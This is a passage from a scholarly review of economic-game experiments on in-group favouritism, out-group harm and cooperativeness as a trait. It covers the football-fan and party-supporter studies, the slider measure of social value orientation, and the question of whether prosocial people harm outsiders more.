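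Resentment does seem to bring out hostility. Weisel and Böhm cite an experiment by Halevy and others in which groups that were worse off than their opponents showed more out-group hate in this game.

### Football fans and party supporters

Groups that an experimenter creates on the spot have no reason to be hostile to each other, so Weisel and Böhm recruited people who already belonged to rival groups. In their first study, 395 fans of four German football clubs played online. Borussia Dortmund and Schalke 04 are bitter local rivals, as are Cologne and Bayer Leverkusen. Each fan learned that they were in a group with two other fans of their own club, and that their opponents were three fans of the fierce rival, of a club with no special rivalry, or of their own club.

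Each fan played the original game, the maximizing-difference game, or a variant that Weisel and Böhm devised. In the variant, a fan who pays into the between-group pool gives €20 to each insider and each outsider. The within-group pool costs him the same but still helps only insiders. If he chooses it, he denies three outsiders €20 each without gaining anything for himself or his group.

The percentages of fans making each choice were as follows:

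| Game | Kept the money | Helped insiders, spared or helped outsiders | Helped insiders, harmed outsiders or denied them help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42 | not available | 58 |
| Maximizing-difference | 21 | 56 | 23 |
| With help for outsiders | 12 | 53 | 35 |

More than half of the fans hurt the other group when this was the only way to help their own, but fewer than a quarter did so when they had a harmless alternative. That share is still far larger than in the earlier laboratory experiments. The low stakes may partly explain this. The researchers paid only six participants, chosen at random, according to their decisions, so a fan who contributed gave up about 30 cents on average, and hurting the other group cost the same.

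In the second study, 1,550 students at three German universities said which party they supported. Their opponents supported the same party, its usual coalition partner, a party on the other side of the political divide or the far-right National Democratic Party (NPD). Supporters of all four mainstream parties saw the NPD as morally opposed to them. Students contributed less than the fans (36 per cent in the original game and 68 per cent in the other two), but they too contributed more when they could help their group without hurting another.

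The next table shows the approximate percentage of contributors who chose the harsher of the two pools, calculated from Weisel and Böhm's regression estimates. "Harmed" refers to the maximizing-difference game and "denied help" to the new variant.

| Opponents | Fans: harmed | Fans: denied help | Students: harmed | Students: denied help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same club or party | 33 | 13 | 11 | 15 |
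| Other club, or coalition partner | 22 | 37 | 11 | 29 |
| Fierce rival, or opposing party | 33 | 67 | 17 | 33 |
| NPD | – | – | 49 | 85 |

Rivalry did not make people significantly more willing to cause harm. Fans used the harmful pool against their fiercest rivals about as often as against other fans of their own club, so hatred of the rival club can't explain their choices. Some may have enjoyed competing, and others may not have cared which pool they used. Students facing an opposing party also did not make harmful choices significantly more often than students facing their own party.

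Rivalry mattered a great deal when people could deny help. Among the fans who contributed, about one in eight denied it to fans of their own club and about two in three denied it to their fiercest rivals. The money alone doesn't explain why the two games differ, because in both the choice of pool changes each outsider's payoff by €20 and leaves insiders' payoffs the same. But an outsider can lose €20 she already had in the maximizing-difference game, while in the new variant she can miss out on €20 she might have had. People seem to judge these differently. One explanation Weisel and Böhm suggest is that people perhaps blame someone more for causing a loss than for failing to prevent one.

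The distinction may also explain why Tajfel's teenagers seemed more hostile than Halevy's players. The teenagers mostly awarded outsiders fewer points, which is closer to denying help than to taking money away. People who would never damage a rival's property may still decline to hire him. Weisel and Böhm mention a review by Greenwald and Pettigrew, which concluded that discrimination in America today comes mainly from people selectively helping members of advantaged groups.

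The NPD is the exception. Against its supporters, about half of the students who contributed chose to cause harm when they could have avoided it. Even in the original game, the odds that a student would contribute were nearly three times as high against the NPD as against the student's own party. Weisel and Böhm see the even split between the pools as evidence that many people are reluctant to harm even a group they despise. They may be right, but we would also expect an even split from people who don't care what happens to the other group. Indifference doesn't explain as easily why 85 per cent denied the NPD free help, since indifferent people should have divided evenly there too.

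These students were choosing how to treat supporters of an extremist party, and many would probably defend their choice on moral grounds. Experimenters who call it "out-group hate" are describing a preference over payoffs, not judging the reasons for it.

### Victims who cannot hit back

In all of these games both groups have the same options, and a player may hold back because she expects the other side to do the same. Cacault and colleagues suspected that fear of retaliation was keeping people peaceful, so they designed a game in which one group could harm another that could not retaliate.

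They placed students in Lausanne in groups of three, each marked by the colour of its shirts. In every one of six rounds, each student had 30 units of money. Control groups played an ordinary public goods game with one pool, Project A, which doubled what they put in. Each group of aggressors had two more options:

| Project | Each unit gives the aggressor's group | Each unit costs the victims |
|---|---|---|
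| A | 2 units | 0 |
| B | 2 units | 1 unit |
| C | 0 | 1 unit |

Projects A and B are equally good for the aggressors, so the aggressors gain nothing from the harm B does to the victims. A student gets back two thirds of a unit put into A or B but nothing from a unit put into C, which only harms the victims. The victims played the public goods game among themselves and could not protect themselves or punish the aggressors.

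Aggressors put about 9 units per round into A, 5 into B and 1 into C. Each victim therefore lost about 6 units a round, a fifth of what they started with. Cacault and colleagues call this behaviour *strong aggression*, meaning harm that doesn't benefit the aggressor's group and has no strategic purpose. Harm was much more common when it also benefited insiders, although the same benefit was available without any harm.

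After the game, the researchers asked the 48 aggressors why they made their choices. Of the 33 who had used Project B, 12 said they wanted to harm the other group while helping their own, and five simply wanted to harm it. Six thought B was the safest or most profitable project, and three said they saw no difference between A and B. Of the 18 who had put something into C, 12 said they wanted to harm the other group, and three said they were just testing it. So a quarter of the aggressors admitted paying to make the other group poorer. Of the 44 who had used Project A, 13 said they chose it to help their group without harming the other one.

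The evidence that retaliation explains the difference is weaker. Cacault and colleagues did not run a version in which the victims could retaliate, so they compared their results with other researchers' experiments, which differed in several other ways. In particular, Project C had no purpose except destruction, and listing it may have suggested to students that the experimenters expected some of them to use it. And Halevy's players almost never caused harm even when they chose only once and nobody could retaliate. The Lausanne experiment does show that some people will hurt another group without any quarrel, history or gain, which had looked very rare in the earlier games.

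Aggressors also kept cooperating with one another for longer. In the control groups, contributions fell by about 1.9 units a round, as they usually do in repeated public goods games. Among the aggressors, total contributions to Projects A and B, which helped insiders, fell by only about 0.5 units a round. Over the whole game, aggressors did not contribute significantly more than the control groups, but the difference in trend was statistically significant. Cacault and colleagues see this as support for the theory that generosity within groups and hostility between them evolved together. Victims also kept up their cooperation better than the control groups, and how much harm they had suffered in the previous round made no measurable difference.

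## Cooperativeness as a personal trait: what carries over between games

The aggressors in Lausanne all faced the same rules, but some paid to hurt the other group and others took care not to, so the difference came from the players. It may reflect a lasting disposition, which should also show up in other games and in daily life, or a passing mood, a guess about what the other players would do, or a misreading of the instructions. To find out, researchers have the same people play several games, or measure their concern for others directly and test what that concern predicts.

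### Six choices and an angle

*Social value orientation* is a person's tendency to weigh other people's payoffs against their own. *Measuring Social Value Orientation* (Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf, 2011) introduced the slider task to measure it. A participant sees six lines, one at a time. Each point on a line is a pair of payoffs, one for her and one for an anonymous other person, and she marks the point she likes best. The table lists the ends of each line and the choices of an imaginary participant, Ann. The first number in each pair is Ann's payoff.

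| Line | One end | Other end | Ann's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85, 85 | 85, 15 | 85, 85 |
| 2 | 85, 15 | 100, 50 | 100, 50 |
| 3 | 50, 100 | 85, 85 | 85, 85 |
| 4 | 50, 100 | 85, 15 | 64, 66 |
| 5 | 100, 50 | 50, 100 | 75, 75 |
| 6 | 100, 50 | 85, 85 | 91, 71 |

The six lines connect four points, each preferred by one type of person. An altruist prefers 50, 100 (50 for herself, 100 for the other person), because it gives the other person the most. A prosocial person prefers 85, 85, an individualist 100, 50, and a competitor 85, 15, which puts her furthest ahead. Line 2 runs from 85, 15 to 100, 50. Both people earn more at 100, 50, so only someone who wants to widen her lead from 50 to 70 would give up 15 to choose 85, 15.

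The score is an angle:

angle = arctan [(average for the other person − 50) ÷ (average for oneself − 50)]

Murphy and colleagues subtract 50 because the four points lie on a circle centred on 50, 50. Ann's six choices give her 83.3 on average and the other person 72. Subtracting 50 leaves 33.3 and 22, and 22 ÷ 33.3 is 0.66, the tangent of 33.4 degrees, which is Ann's score. An individualist who takes the most for herself on every line, and gives the other person the full 85 on line 1 because her own payoff stays the same, scores 7.82 degrees.

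Murphy and colleagues sorted people into types by working out the angles that perfectly consistent people of each type would get, then drawing each boundary halfway between neighbouring types.

| Type | Angle of a perfectly consistent person | Range for the type |
|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 61.39 | above 57.15 |
| Prosocial | 37.09 to 52.91 | 22.45 to 57.15 |
| Individualist | −7.82 to 7.82 | −12.04 to 22.45 |
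| Competitor | −16.26 | below −12.04 |

Ann is prosocial. Researchers often combine individualists and competitors as "proself". The boundary between prosocial and individualist matters most, since nearly everyone is one or the other, but a person can be classed as prosocial without reading the numbers. If she marks the middle of every line, she gives herself an average of 80 and the other person 62.5. Her angle is then 22.6 degrees, which makes her just barely prosocial. *Comparing the Slider Measure of Social Value Orientation with Its Main Alternatives* also found that the task sorts random answers unevenly among the categories.

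For people who do read the numbers, the score is stable. Murphy and colleagues tested 46 people twice, a week apart, and the two sets of angles had a correlation of 0.915. (Correlations run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means the paired scores lie exactly on a rising straight line.) The slider put 89 per cent of people in the same category both times, compared with about 70 per cent for two older measures. Across all three measures, about 59 per cent of people were prosocial, 35 per cent individualist and a few competitive.

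The prosocial category includes people with different aims. Murphy and colleagues added nine lines of possible splits, on which the most equal split and the largest total lay at different points. Of 79 consistently prosocial people, 54 per cent made choices closer to the most equal split and 45 per cent closer to the largest total.

### How a correlation can be real and still say little about one person

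People's scores on the slider task predict how they play a game much less well than they predict their scores when they repeat the task. In a second study, Murphy and colleagues had 100 people complete the task and then play a prisoner's dilemma once, anonymously. People with larger angles cooperated more often, but the correlation was only 0.239. That is still close to the highest correlation in Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020), which pooled 770 studies of personality and play in economic games and found correlations from −0.18 to 0.26 for the traits it examined.

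Suppose that 1,000 people play two different games, that half of them cooperate in each, and that the correlation between the two choices is 0.3. The numbers then look like this:

| | Cooperate in game 2 | Defect in game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate in game 1** | 325 | 175 |
| **Defect in game 1** | 175 | 325 |

Of the 500 people who cooperated in game 1, 325 cooperated again in game 2. If the two choices were unrelated, about 250 would have done so, and chance would rarely move that number by more than 16, so the link is almost certainly real. It can also help someone choose a group, because about 65 of every 100 people who cooperated in game 1 will cooperate in game 2, compared with about 35 of every 100 who defected.

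If we know only that Ann cooperated in game 1, we will mispredict her choice in game 2 about one time in three, compared with half the time without that knowledge. Chance has a large effect on any single choice, so a correlation of 0.3 between single choices is compatible with a fairly strong underlying trait.

Averaging over many choices removes much of the chance variation. If any two of a person's choices have a correlation of 0.3, her total over twelve choices will have a correlation of (12 × 0.3) ÷ (1 + 11 × 0.3), or 0.84, with her total over twelve others. In *Personality predicts social preferences* (Brocklebank, 2011), 67 people played 12 different games for real money, twice over two weeks, and the correlation over time was also 0.84. The match is partly luck, since people were repeating the same games. Still, it shows how a researcher who looks at totals can report that cooperation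 is highly stable and one who looks at single choices that it's barely predictable, even though both are describing much the same behaviour.

### The cooperative phenotype

The best-known claim that cooperativeness is a trait comes from Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand (2014), who called it the *cooperative phenotype*. Among more than 1,400 people, those who paid to benefit others in one game tended to do so in other games. Cooperative decisions made about four months apart were correlated about as strongly as those in different games. But people who cooperated more were not more likely to pay to punish someone who had broken a norm, so generosity and readiness to punish seem to be separate dispositions.

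*Extending the cooperative phenotype* (2017) tested more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States and again found that people who cooperated more in one game tended to cooperate more in others. People who cooperated more also reported more trust in strangers.

The players in these studies might have remembered what they did a few minutes earlier and tried to be consistent. Yamagishi, Mifune and colleagues (2013), in *Is behavioral pro-sociality game-specific?*, made this unlikely by leaving several months between games. The same people played two prisoner's dilemmas, a trust game (in both roles), a dictator game and one other game. Their behaviour was strongly consistent across games and was related to their social value orientation.

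Yamagishi and colleagues also found that people's expectations of others were consistent across games and matched their own behaviour. Someone who cooperates in every game may do so because she cares about the other players or because she always expects them to cooperate. The two explanations are hard to separate in these studies, and a person who cooperates only because she expects cooperation might stop when she meets people she trusts less. McAuliffe (2018) also questioned whether the overlap between games reflects a single trait of cooperativeness.

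A person whose average level of cooperation is stable can still be inconsistent from one choice to the next. In *Cooperation in public goods games*, Mullett, McDonald and Brown (2019) had people respond to others' contributions in two kinds of task with matching payoffs. They could predict a person's average level of cooperation in one task from the other, but 28 per cent of responses reversed a preference the same person had shown elsewhere. They concluded that prosociality is a trait in the same way that dislike of risk is. The psychologist Haesevoets, however, describes people's consistency across different games of this kind as rather low.

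### Right on average, wrong about individuals

A theory can predict how many people will cooperate without predicting which ones. In *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences*, Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2010) used four games to show this for inequality aversion, a popular theory that assumes people dislike earning less than others and, usually to a lesser degree, earning more.

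One of the four was a public goods game for two players, each with £10. Every £1 contributed paid 70 pence to each of them. If a player who is ahead contributes £1, she loses 30 pence and the other player gains 70 pence, so her lead shrinks by £1. According to the theory, she'll contribute only if she is willing to give up at least 30 pence to shrink her lead by that much.

Blanco and colleagues measured this willingness in a separate game, in which each player chose repeatedly between keeping £20 while a partner got nothing and an equal split of varying size. Of the 61 people whose answers were consistent enough to use, 20 fell below the threshold of 30 pence, so the theory implies that at least 20 people should contribute little or nothing. The theory did well on the totals, since 25 people contributed less than half of their money.

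But they were mostly different people. Of the 20 who were supposed to contribute nothing, 10 contributed at least half of their money, as did 26 of the other 41. The difference between 50 and 63 per cent was well within the range of chance.

The people themselves weren't behaving at random. These are some of the correlations between their choices:

| | Contribution to the public good | Cooperating first | Cooperating after the partner has | Sacrificing money for equality |
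|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperating first** | 0.24 | – | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| **Cooperating after the partner has** | 0.41 | 0.43 | – | 0.34 |
| **Smallest offer accepted** | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.19 | −0.03 |

In a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves before the other, people who repaid a partner's cooperation when moving second also tended to cooperate when moving first and to contribute to the public good. Blanco and colleagues think this reflects reciprocity, and a belief that others will behave as one would oneself, more than a dislike of unequal payoffs. That would explain why choices in the game about equal splits, where the partner could not respond, predicted so little about behavior in the public goods game.

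"Smallest offer accepted" comes from the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to split £20 and the other can accept the split or reject it, leaving both with nothing. Rejecting a poor offer costs the second player money and punishes the proposer. People who would accept only larger offers were hardly more cooperative than others, which matches what Peysakhovich and colleagues found about punishment.

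Only 20 of the 61 people were consistent in everyday terms. Nine offered an equal split, cooperated in both roles and contributed at least half of their money, and 11 did none of these. The other 41 were generous in some games and not in others.

### Boxes, phones and charity buckets

All of this evidence comes from games, and the economists Steven Levitt and John List argued in 2007 that games might reveal little about the rest of life. *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 2015) summarises their six objections. Experimenters watch the players, and players can't be sure of staying anonymous. The setting affects behaviour in ways that the experimenter can't fully control. The stakes and the people differ from those in real life, and the rules limit what players can do and for how long.

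Levitt and List's critics replied that daily life isn't a neutral standard either. Falk and Heckman (2009) defended the laboratory because its control lets researchers isolate causes, and noted that findings from one field setting may not hold in another. Camerer (2011) argued that laboratory and field results usually agree when researchers match the settings closely. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez accept that laboratory experiments are necessary, but worry about games that strip away all context to measure generosity. Few earlier studies had compared more than one game with more than one real situation.

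The study recruited 363 people, mostly students and former students in London, for three sessions in one week. In the first session, participants reported how often they had done things such as giving money to charity or carrying a stranger's belongings. In the second, they played dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games. In the third, they did an unrelated task and received £30, partly in coins. As each participant left, a research assistant outside made one of five requests.

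| Request | Number of people | Share who helped or gave |
|---|---|---|
| Help carry two boxes to the basement | 50 | 88% |
| Lend a phone for a quick call | 44 | 70% |
| Give to a children's charity | 59 | 58% |
| Give to an environmental charity | 73 | 33% |
| Give to the laboratory's research fund | 48 | 50% |

The participants' choices were fairly consistent from game to game, but they hardly predicted what people did outside the games. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez calculated 48 correlations between game decisions and responses to the requests, and only one was statistically significant. Chance alone would produce two or three. LSE's *Learning about pro social behaviours out of the lab*, which describes the published version of the study, reports one significant correlation out of 40, and none after correcting for the number of tests. Game decisions correlated slightly more strongly with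 what participants said about their past, but no correlation was above 0.2.

The samples were small. With 50 people, a study will miss a true correlation of 0.3 almost half the time, and some of the game decisions came from only half of the participants. Nearly everyone carried the boxes, so there was little variation to predict. Yet if correlations of 0.3 had been common, well over a dozen of the 48 should have been significant, so the true correlations must have been much weaker.

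The participants also faced different pressures in the two settings. They made their game decisions anonymously on a computer, but someone asked for their phone in person, so they may have lent it more out of embarrassment than generosity. Lending the phone was also a single act, which chance can affect as much as a single choice in a game. A record of everything a person did for others over a year would be a fairer test, but few researchers have the resources to collect one.

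The wider literature gives the games somewhat more support. *On the external validity of social preference games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez, 2019) also includes a meta-analysis of other studies that compared games with behaviour in the field. About 40 per cent of the correlations were statistically significant, and the average correlation was 0.14. In a table like the one above, that would mean 57 per cent of those who cooperated in the game also helped outside it, compared with 43 per cent of those who defected. Researchers publish positive findings more readily than negative ones, so the real average may be lower. Cooperativeness seems to be a trait, and games do measure it, but one game played once measures it badly, and many other things also affect whether someone stops to help.

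### The trait without the outsider

The slider task, like the standard games, has no outsiders, so a high score means that a person will pay to benefit whoever she is paired with. She may care about people in general, or only about whoever is her partner at the moment. The requests in London did include helping people outside the laboratory, such as children in developing countries, but nobody lost anything when a participant said yes.

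When cooperation harms outsiders, a person may contribute differently across games while acting on the same motive. Suppose Ann and Ben each play an ordinary public goods game and then Delaney and Jacobson's version, where every token contributed costs two outsiders more than the group gains. Ben contributes generously in both games, while Ann contributes generously in the first and nothing in the second. A researcher looking for a cooperative phenotype would find it in Ben and describe Ann as unpredictable. Yet Ann may have acted on the same concern for everyone affected in both games, and Ben may have cared only about his group.

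## Do the most cooperative people do the most harm to outsiders?

If most cooperative people are like Ben, who contributed even when it harmed outsiders, the people with the highest cooperation scores should do outsiders the most harm. Researchers test this by measuring people's cooperativeness in one task and giving them a chance to favour insiders or hurt outsiders in another. Their results conflict. *Prosociality in the economic Dictator Game is associated with less parochialism* (Mosleh, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) lists two earlier studies in which more prosocial people were also more parochial, one that found no link, and three in which they were less parochial.

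### A contest between groups

The main evidence that cooperative people do more harm comes from a Barcelona experiment reported in *Parochial altruism in inter-group conflicts* (Abbink, Brandts and colleagues, 2012), in which 128 students played a prisoner's dilemma once and then competed in groups. Each student said what they would do in the dilemma if their partner cooperated and if their partner defected. About 47 per cent would defect either way, about 48 per cent would cooperate only if their partner did, and 3 per cent would always cooperate. The researchers classed the first group as proself and the other two as prosocial. The students didn't learn the outcome of the dilemma until the contest was over.

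In the contest, two groups of four competed for a prize of 2,000 units, which the winners split equally. Each student had 1,000 units a round and decided how much to spend on the fight. The chance of winning depended on how much each side spent:

chance that Ann's group wins = Ann's group's spending ÷ both groups' spending

If Ann's group spends 300 and the other group spends 100, Ann's group wins three times out of four. Neither group gets back what it spent. Spending only affects who gets the prize, so the eight students together do best when they spend almost nothing.

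Abbink and colleagues calculated how much each group would spend if all its members had the same aim. The last column gives the average amount each student would then have.

| What the players care about | Spending per group | Average payoff per player |
|---|---|---|
| The total for all eight | 1 in one group, 0 in the other | 1,250 |
| Their own earnings | 125 | 1,219 |
| Their own group's earnings | 500 | 1,125 |
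| Their own group's lead over the other | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In the last row, the two groups spend 2,000 units fighting over 2,000 units, and the prize might as well not exist.

The same groups met for 20 rounds. At first they spent about as much as players who care only about their lead, and by the end about as much as players who care about their own group's earnings. Students who had been prosocial in the dilemma spent more on the contest than proself students (*p* = 0.035; chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3.5 per cent of the time).

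In a second version, students could pay 1 unit to take 10 units from a member of their own group. Spending rose so much that on average the two groups together spent more than the prize was worth. Students who spent a lot mostly punished those who spent little. Prosocial students again spent more, by a similar margin, but the difference was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.144).

Abbink and colleagues concluded that the students were both generous towards their own group and hostile towards the other. They argued that general nastiness could not explain the fighting, because the people who fought hardest had been kind in the dilemma, and nor could kindness to insiders, because the students punished one another into spending more than was good for their own group.

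Corr and colleagues object that the contest is itself a public good. If both groups are spending 125 units, one more unit from Ann raises her group's chance of winning by about 0.2 percentage points, which is worth about 1 unit to each of the four members, or 4 to the group. If both groups are spending 500, one more unit is worth only a quarter of a unit to each member, so the group breaks even. Between these two levels of spending, the contest works like an ordinary four-player public goods game, in which each contributor gets back between a quarter of a token and a whole token for each token contributed. People who cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma also contribute to public goods, so we should expect them to spend more in the contest even if they have nothing against the other group.

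This explains why prosocial students outspent proself students, but not why groups spent more than 500, since beyond that point they were losing money. Hostility could explain the excess, but so could a love of winning or a poor grasp of the odds. A student who has spent heavily may also punish a free rider out of resentment, as people do in ordinary public goods games, without considering whether her group should be spending more. We also can't tell from comparing prosocial and proself students who was responsible for the excess.

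The evidence is also limited by the small sample. The study had 128 students, but students in a contest react to one another, so Abbink and colleagues treated each pair of competing groups as a single observation. This left 16 observations across the two versions.

### Which pool prosocial people choose

In the Barcelona contest, a student could help her group only by reducing the other group's chances. The maximizing-difference game separates helping insiders from harming outsiders by offering two pools. Both help insiders equally, but one also costs outsiders money. If prosocial people are hostile to outsiders, they should put more into the harmful pool than proself people do.

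Carsten De Dreu ran this test in 2010. According to Corr and colleagues, his prosocial participants gave more than proself participants to the pool that helped insiders without harming outsiders, but the two types gave the same amount to the pool that harmed outsiders. Mosleh and colleagues count this study among those that link prosociality to parochialism, while Corr and colleagues read it as evidence that hostility to outsiders is unrelated to prosociality. Both describe the data correctly but disagree about whether helping only insiders counts as parochial when nobody else loses.

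*In intergroup conflict, self-sacrifice is stronger among pro-social individuals* (De Dreu, Dussel and Ten Velden, 2015) found the same pattern among 45 prosocial and 50 proself people, who played in groups of three with €10 each. On average, people put €4.30 into the harmless pool and €2.11 into the harmful one. Prosocial people kept less and gave more to the harmless pool than proself people did, but the two types did not differ significantly in what they gave to the harmful pool.

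Prosocial and proself people did about as much harm as each other, although harm made up a smaller share of what prosocial people gave. More than half of each type put something into both pools at some point in their five decisions.

De Dreu and colleagues also tested whether people are more hostile when they have less self-control. Before the game, half of the participants did a tiring task, naming the colours of words such as "blue" printed in red. They then put more into the harmful pool than people who had done an easy version of the task. Böhm (2016), in *Intuitive Participation in Aggressive Intergroup Conflict*, points out that even the tired participants put more into the harmless pool than into the harmful one, so they seem to have become less considerate of outsiders rather than keen to hurt them. He suggests calling a lack of goodwill *weak* parochial altruism and actual ill will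 *strong* parochial altruism. The effect may not be reliable, because the same kind of task made no difference in two later, larger experiments with related games.

*Who Does (Not) Participate in Intergroup Conflict* (Thielmann and Böhm, 2016) related two measures of prosociality to behaviour in several variants of the intergroup prisoner's dilemma. The measures were social value orientation and Honesty-Humility, a personality trait that combines sincerity, fairness and modesty with a reluctance to exploit people. The results contradicted the view that prosocial people fuel conflicts between groups.

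### Generous people and their bias

Corr and colleagues wanted to know whether the people who are most generous to insiders also favour them most. Their 48 participants at the University of East Anglia belonged to a red or a blue group and played public goods and trust games in pairs, sometimes with an insider and sometimes with an outsider. Another 62 people played without any groups. Corr and colleagues defined three quantities:

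- in-group bias = generosity to insiders − generosity to outsiders
- in-group "love" = generosity to insiders − generosity when there are no groups
- out-group "hate" = generosity when there are no groups − generosity to outsiders

"Love" and "hate" here refer to differences in how much people give, not to motives. A player who gives outsiders a little less than she would give a stranger shows "hate" by this definition, even though the outsiders still gain. The in-group bias is the sum of the two differences.

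| Share of available money, in per cent | No groups | To insiders | To outsiders | "Love" | "Hate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributed to the public good | 25.6 | 40.0 | 25.8 | 14.4 | −0.2 |
| Sent in the trust game | 39.9 | 48.6 | 33.7 | 8.7 | 6.2 |
| Returned in the trust game | 21.8 | 22.4 | 17.6 | 0.6 | 4.2 |

In the public goods game, people gave outsiders as much as they gave when there were no groups, and gave insiders more. In the trust game, the bias seems to have been a mixture of giving insiders more and outsiders less. Only the extra generosity to insiders in the public goods game differed significantly from play without groups.

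To compare individuals, Corr and colleagues divided each person's bias by their generosity to insiders. Suppose Ann contributes 40 per cent with insiders and 26 per cent with outsiders, while Ben contributes 10 per cent and 6.5 per cent. Ann would seem more parochial if we looked only at the gap, which is four times as large as Ben's, but both contribute 65 per cent as much with outsiders as with insiders. Ann also contributes four times as much with outsiders as Ben does.

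Measured this way, generous people were not significantly more biased than stingy ones. The results are consistent with everyone giving outsiders roughly the same fraction of what they give insiders. Agreeableness, the one personality trait that predicted generosity in general, also predicted generosity to outsiders.

However, 48 people in three sessions may be too few to detect a modest link. On all three measures, the estimated proportional bias was larger among more generous people, but the estimates were too imprecise to distinguish the link from zero. The experiment also measured favouritism rather than harm, because the worst players could do to an outsider was give her nothing.

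Mosleh and colleagues had far more data. They recruited 4,846 people online and randomly assigned them to a yellow or a purple team. Participants moved a circle representing themselves closer to or further from circles representing their team, the other team and everyone. Later, in a dictator game, they chose how much of 40 cents to give to a stranger who had not taken part. The more they gave, the closer they had placed themselves to the circle for everyone and the less they had favored their own team over the other.

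Between these two tasks, the teams voted on a colour. If at least 60 or 70 per cent of people, depending on the session, chose the same colour, each member of that colour's team earned $2 and each member of the other team earned between $0.50 and $1. If neither colour reached the threshold, nobody earned anything. People who gave more in the dictator game were more willing to vote for the other team's colour when the polls showed it winning. Selfish people also had a reason to switch, since losing paid more than deadlock, so self-interest would not explain why generous people switched more often.

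These links are real but very weak. People whose gifts were one standard deviation above average preferred their own team by only 0.06 standard deviations less than average. That is hardly enough to predict how any one person will treat outsiders, but it counts against the claim that generous people are generally more parochial.

### When helping the group starts to cost outsiders

The most direct test comes from *Parochial cooperation in nested intergroup dilemmas is reduced when it harms out-groups* (Aaldering, Ten Velden and colleagues, 2018). It gave people a way to help everyone and varied only how helping insiders affected outsiders. The first two experiments had two groups of four players, and each player had ten units to keep or divide between two pools. The table shows what each unit was worth in euros.

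| Use of one unit | The player | Each other insider | Each outsider, harmless version | Each outsider, harmful version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| In-group pool | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Collective pool | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Each participant played only one version. If people want their group to come out ahead, as social identity theory implies, they should give more to the in-group pool in the harmful version, because each unit they give there widens the lead more. If they only want insiders to do well, the loss to outsiders should not affect how much they give.

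In the first experiment, Aaldering and colleagues analysed the choices of 101 students whom they could classify as prosocial or proself. The second had 174 participants. In both, people gave more on average to the in-group pool than to the collective one, and about two thirds of them favoured the in-group pool. But they gave less to the in-group pool when it harmed outsiders, and prosocial people accounted for the whole drop. The table shows roughly how many units out of ten each type put into the in-group pool on average, calculated from the reported averages and confidence intervals.

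| | Harmless version | Harmful version |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, prosocial | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| Experiment 1, proself | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Experiment 2, prosocial | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| Experiment 2, proself | 2.7 | 2.7 |

Prosocial people were parochial as long as it hurt nobody, while proself people, most of them individualists, were equally parochial whether or not it hurt outsiders. When helping insiders hurt outsiders, prosocial people did no more damage than proself people, and in the first experiment they seem to have done less. But they still put about a quarter of their units into a pool that cost each outsider €0.25 a unit, even though they could have helped insiders without hurting outsiders.

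Another possible explanation for the drop is that prosocial people were aiming for the largest total payoff and had no special reluctance to harm anyone. In the harmless version, a unit in either pool produces €2 for the eight players together. In the harmful version, a unit in the in-group pool gives insiders €2 but costs outsiders €1, so it produces no more in total than a unit the player keeps.

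The third experiment tested this with 169 participants, who could use a harmless in-group pool, a harmful one and a collective pool in the same game. In one version, the collective pool paid as much in total as the harmless in-group pool, and in the other it paid much more.

| Use of €1 | Each insider | Each outsider | All eight together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it | €1 to the player only | 0 | €1.00 |
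| Harmless in-group pool | €0.50 | 0 | €2.00 |
| Harmful in-group pool | €0.50 | −€0.25 | €1.00 |
| Collective pool, lower return | €0.25 | €0.25 | €2.00 |
| Collective pool, higher return | €0.40 | €0.40 | €3.20 |

The article's payoff table lists a loss of €0.25 to each outsider per euro contributed to the harmful pool, but its description of the instructions gives the loss as €0.50, which would make the pool's gains and losses cancel out.

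Out of €10, participants kept €4.04 on average and put €2.94 into the harmless in-group pool, €2.11 into the collective pool and €0.91 into the harmful one. Seven in ten gave more to the harmless in-group pool than to the harmful one, and only one in twelve did the reverse. People with high social value orientation scores gave about €2.60 more to the harmless pool than to the harmful one, compared with €1.40 more for people with low scores (proself people). Proself people were therefore not indifferent to harm when both pools were available. The finding that they are parochial regardless of the consequences holds for the first two experiments but not fully for the third.

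Raising the return on the collective pool did not change how much prosocial people put into the harmless in-group pool. With the higher return, each euro they put there gave every insider 10 cents more than the collective pool would have, and every outsider 40 cents less. Someone trying to maximise everyone's total earnings would not put money there. These people seem to follow a rule against causing losses that does not require them to share gains. The German football fans made the same distinction when they denied rival fans free money more readily than they took money from them.

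### A game with every option

The maximizing-difference game can also make people who want to help everyone look parochial. Players can only help insiders, hurt outsiders or keep the money, so someone who would like to help all six players will probably help insiders. Aaldering and Böhm added an option to help everyone in *Parochial Versus Universal Cooperation*. In their Intergroup Parochial and Universal Cooperation game, players in groups of four can keep their money or put it into any of three pools. One pool pays 40 per cent of each contribution to every player in both groups. The other two pay 50 per cent of it to each insider, and one of these also takes 25 per cent of it from each outsider.

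Americans who identified as Democrats or Republicans played the game against supporters of the other party. The percentages below show where they put their money. They are approximate because they are the midpoints of the reported confidence intervals.

| Where the money went | Experiment 1 (62 players) | Experiment 2 (94 players) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 33 | 28 |
| Insiders, no harm to outsiders | 25 | 32 |
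| Insiders, with harm to outsiders | 12 | 14 |
| Kept | 30 | 26 |

Players gave as much to everyone, political opponents included, as they did to insiders alone. In the first experiment, another 65 people played the maximizing-difference game and put significantly more into the harmless in-group pool than players who could also give to everyone. So some of what looks like parochialism in that game must come from people who would help everyone if they could. The harmful pool drew a much smaller share in both experiments. An average share of 12 per cent could come from a few people who gave a lot or many who gave a little.

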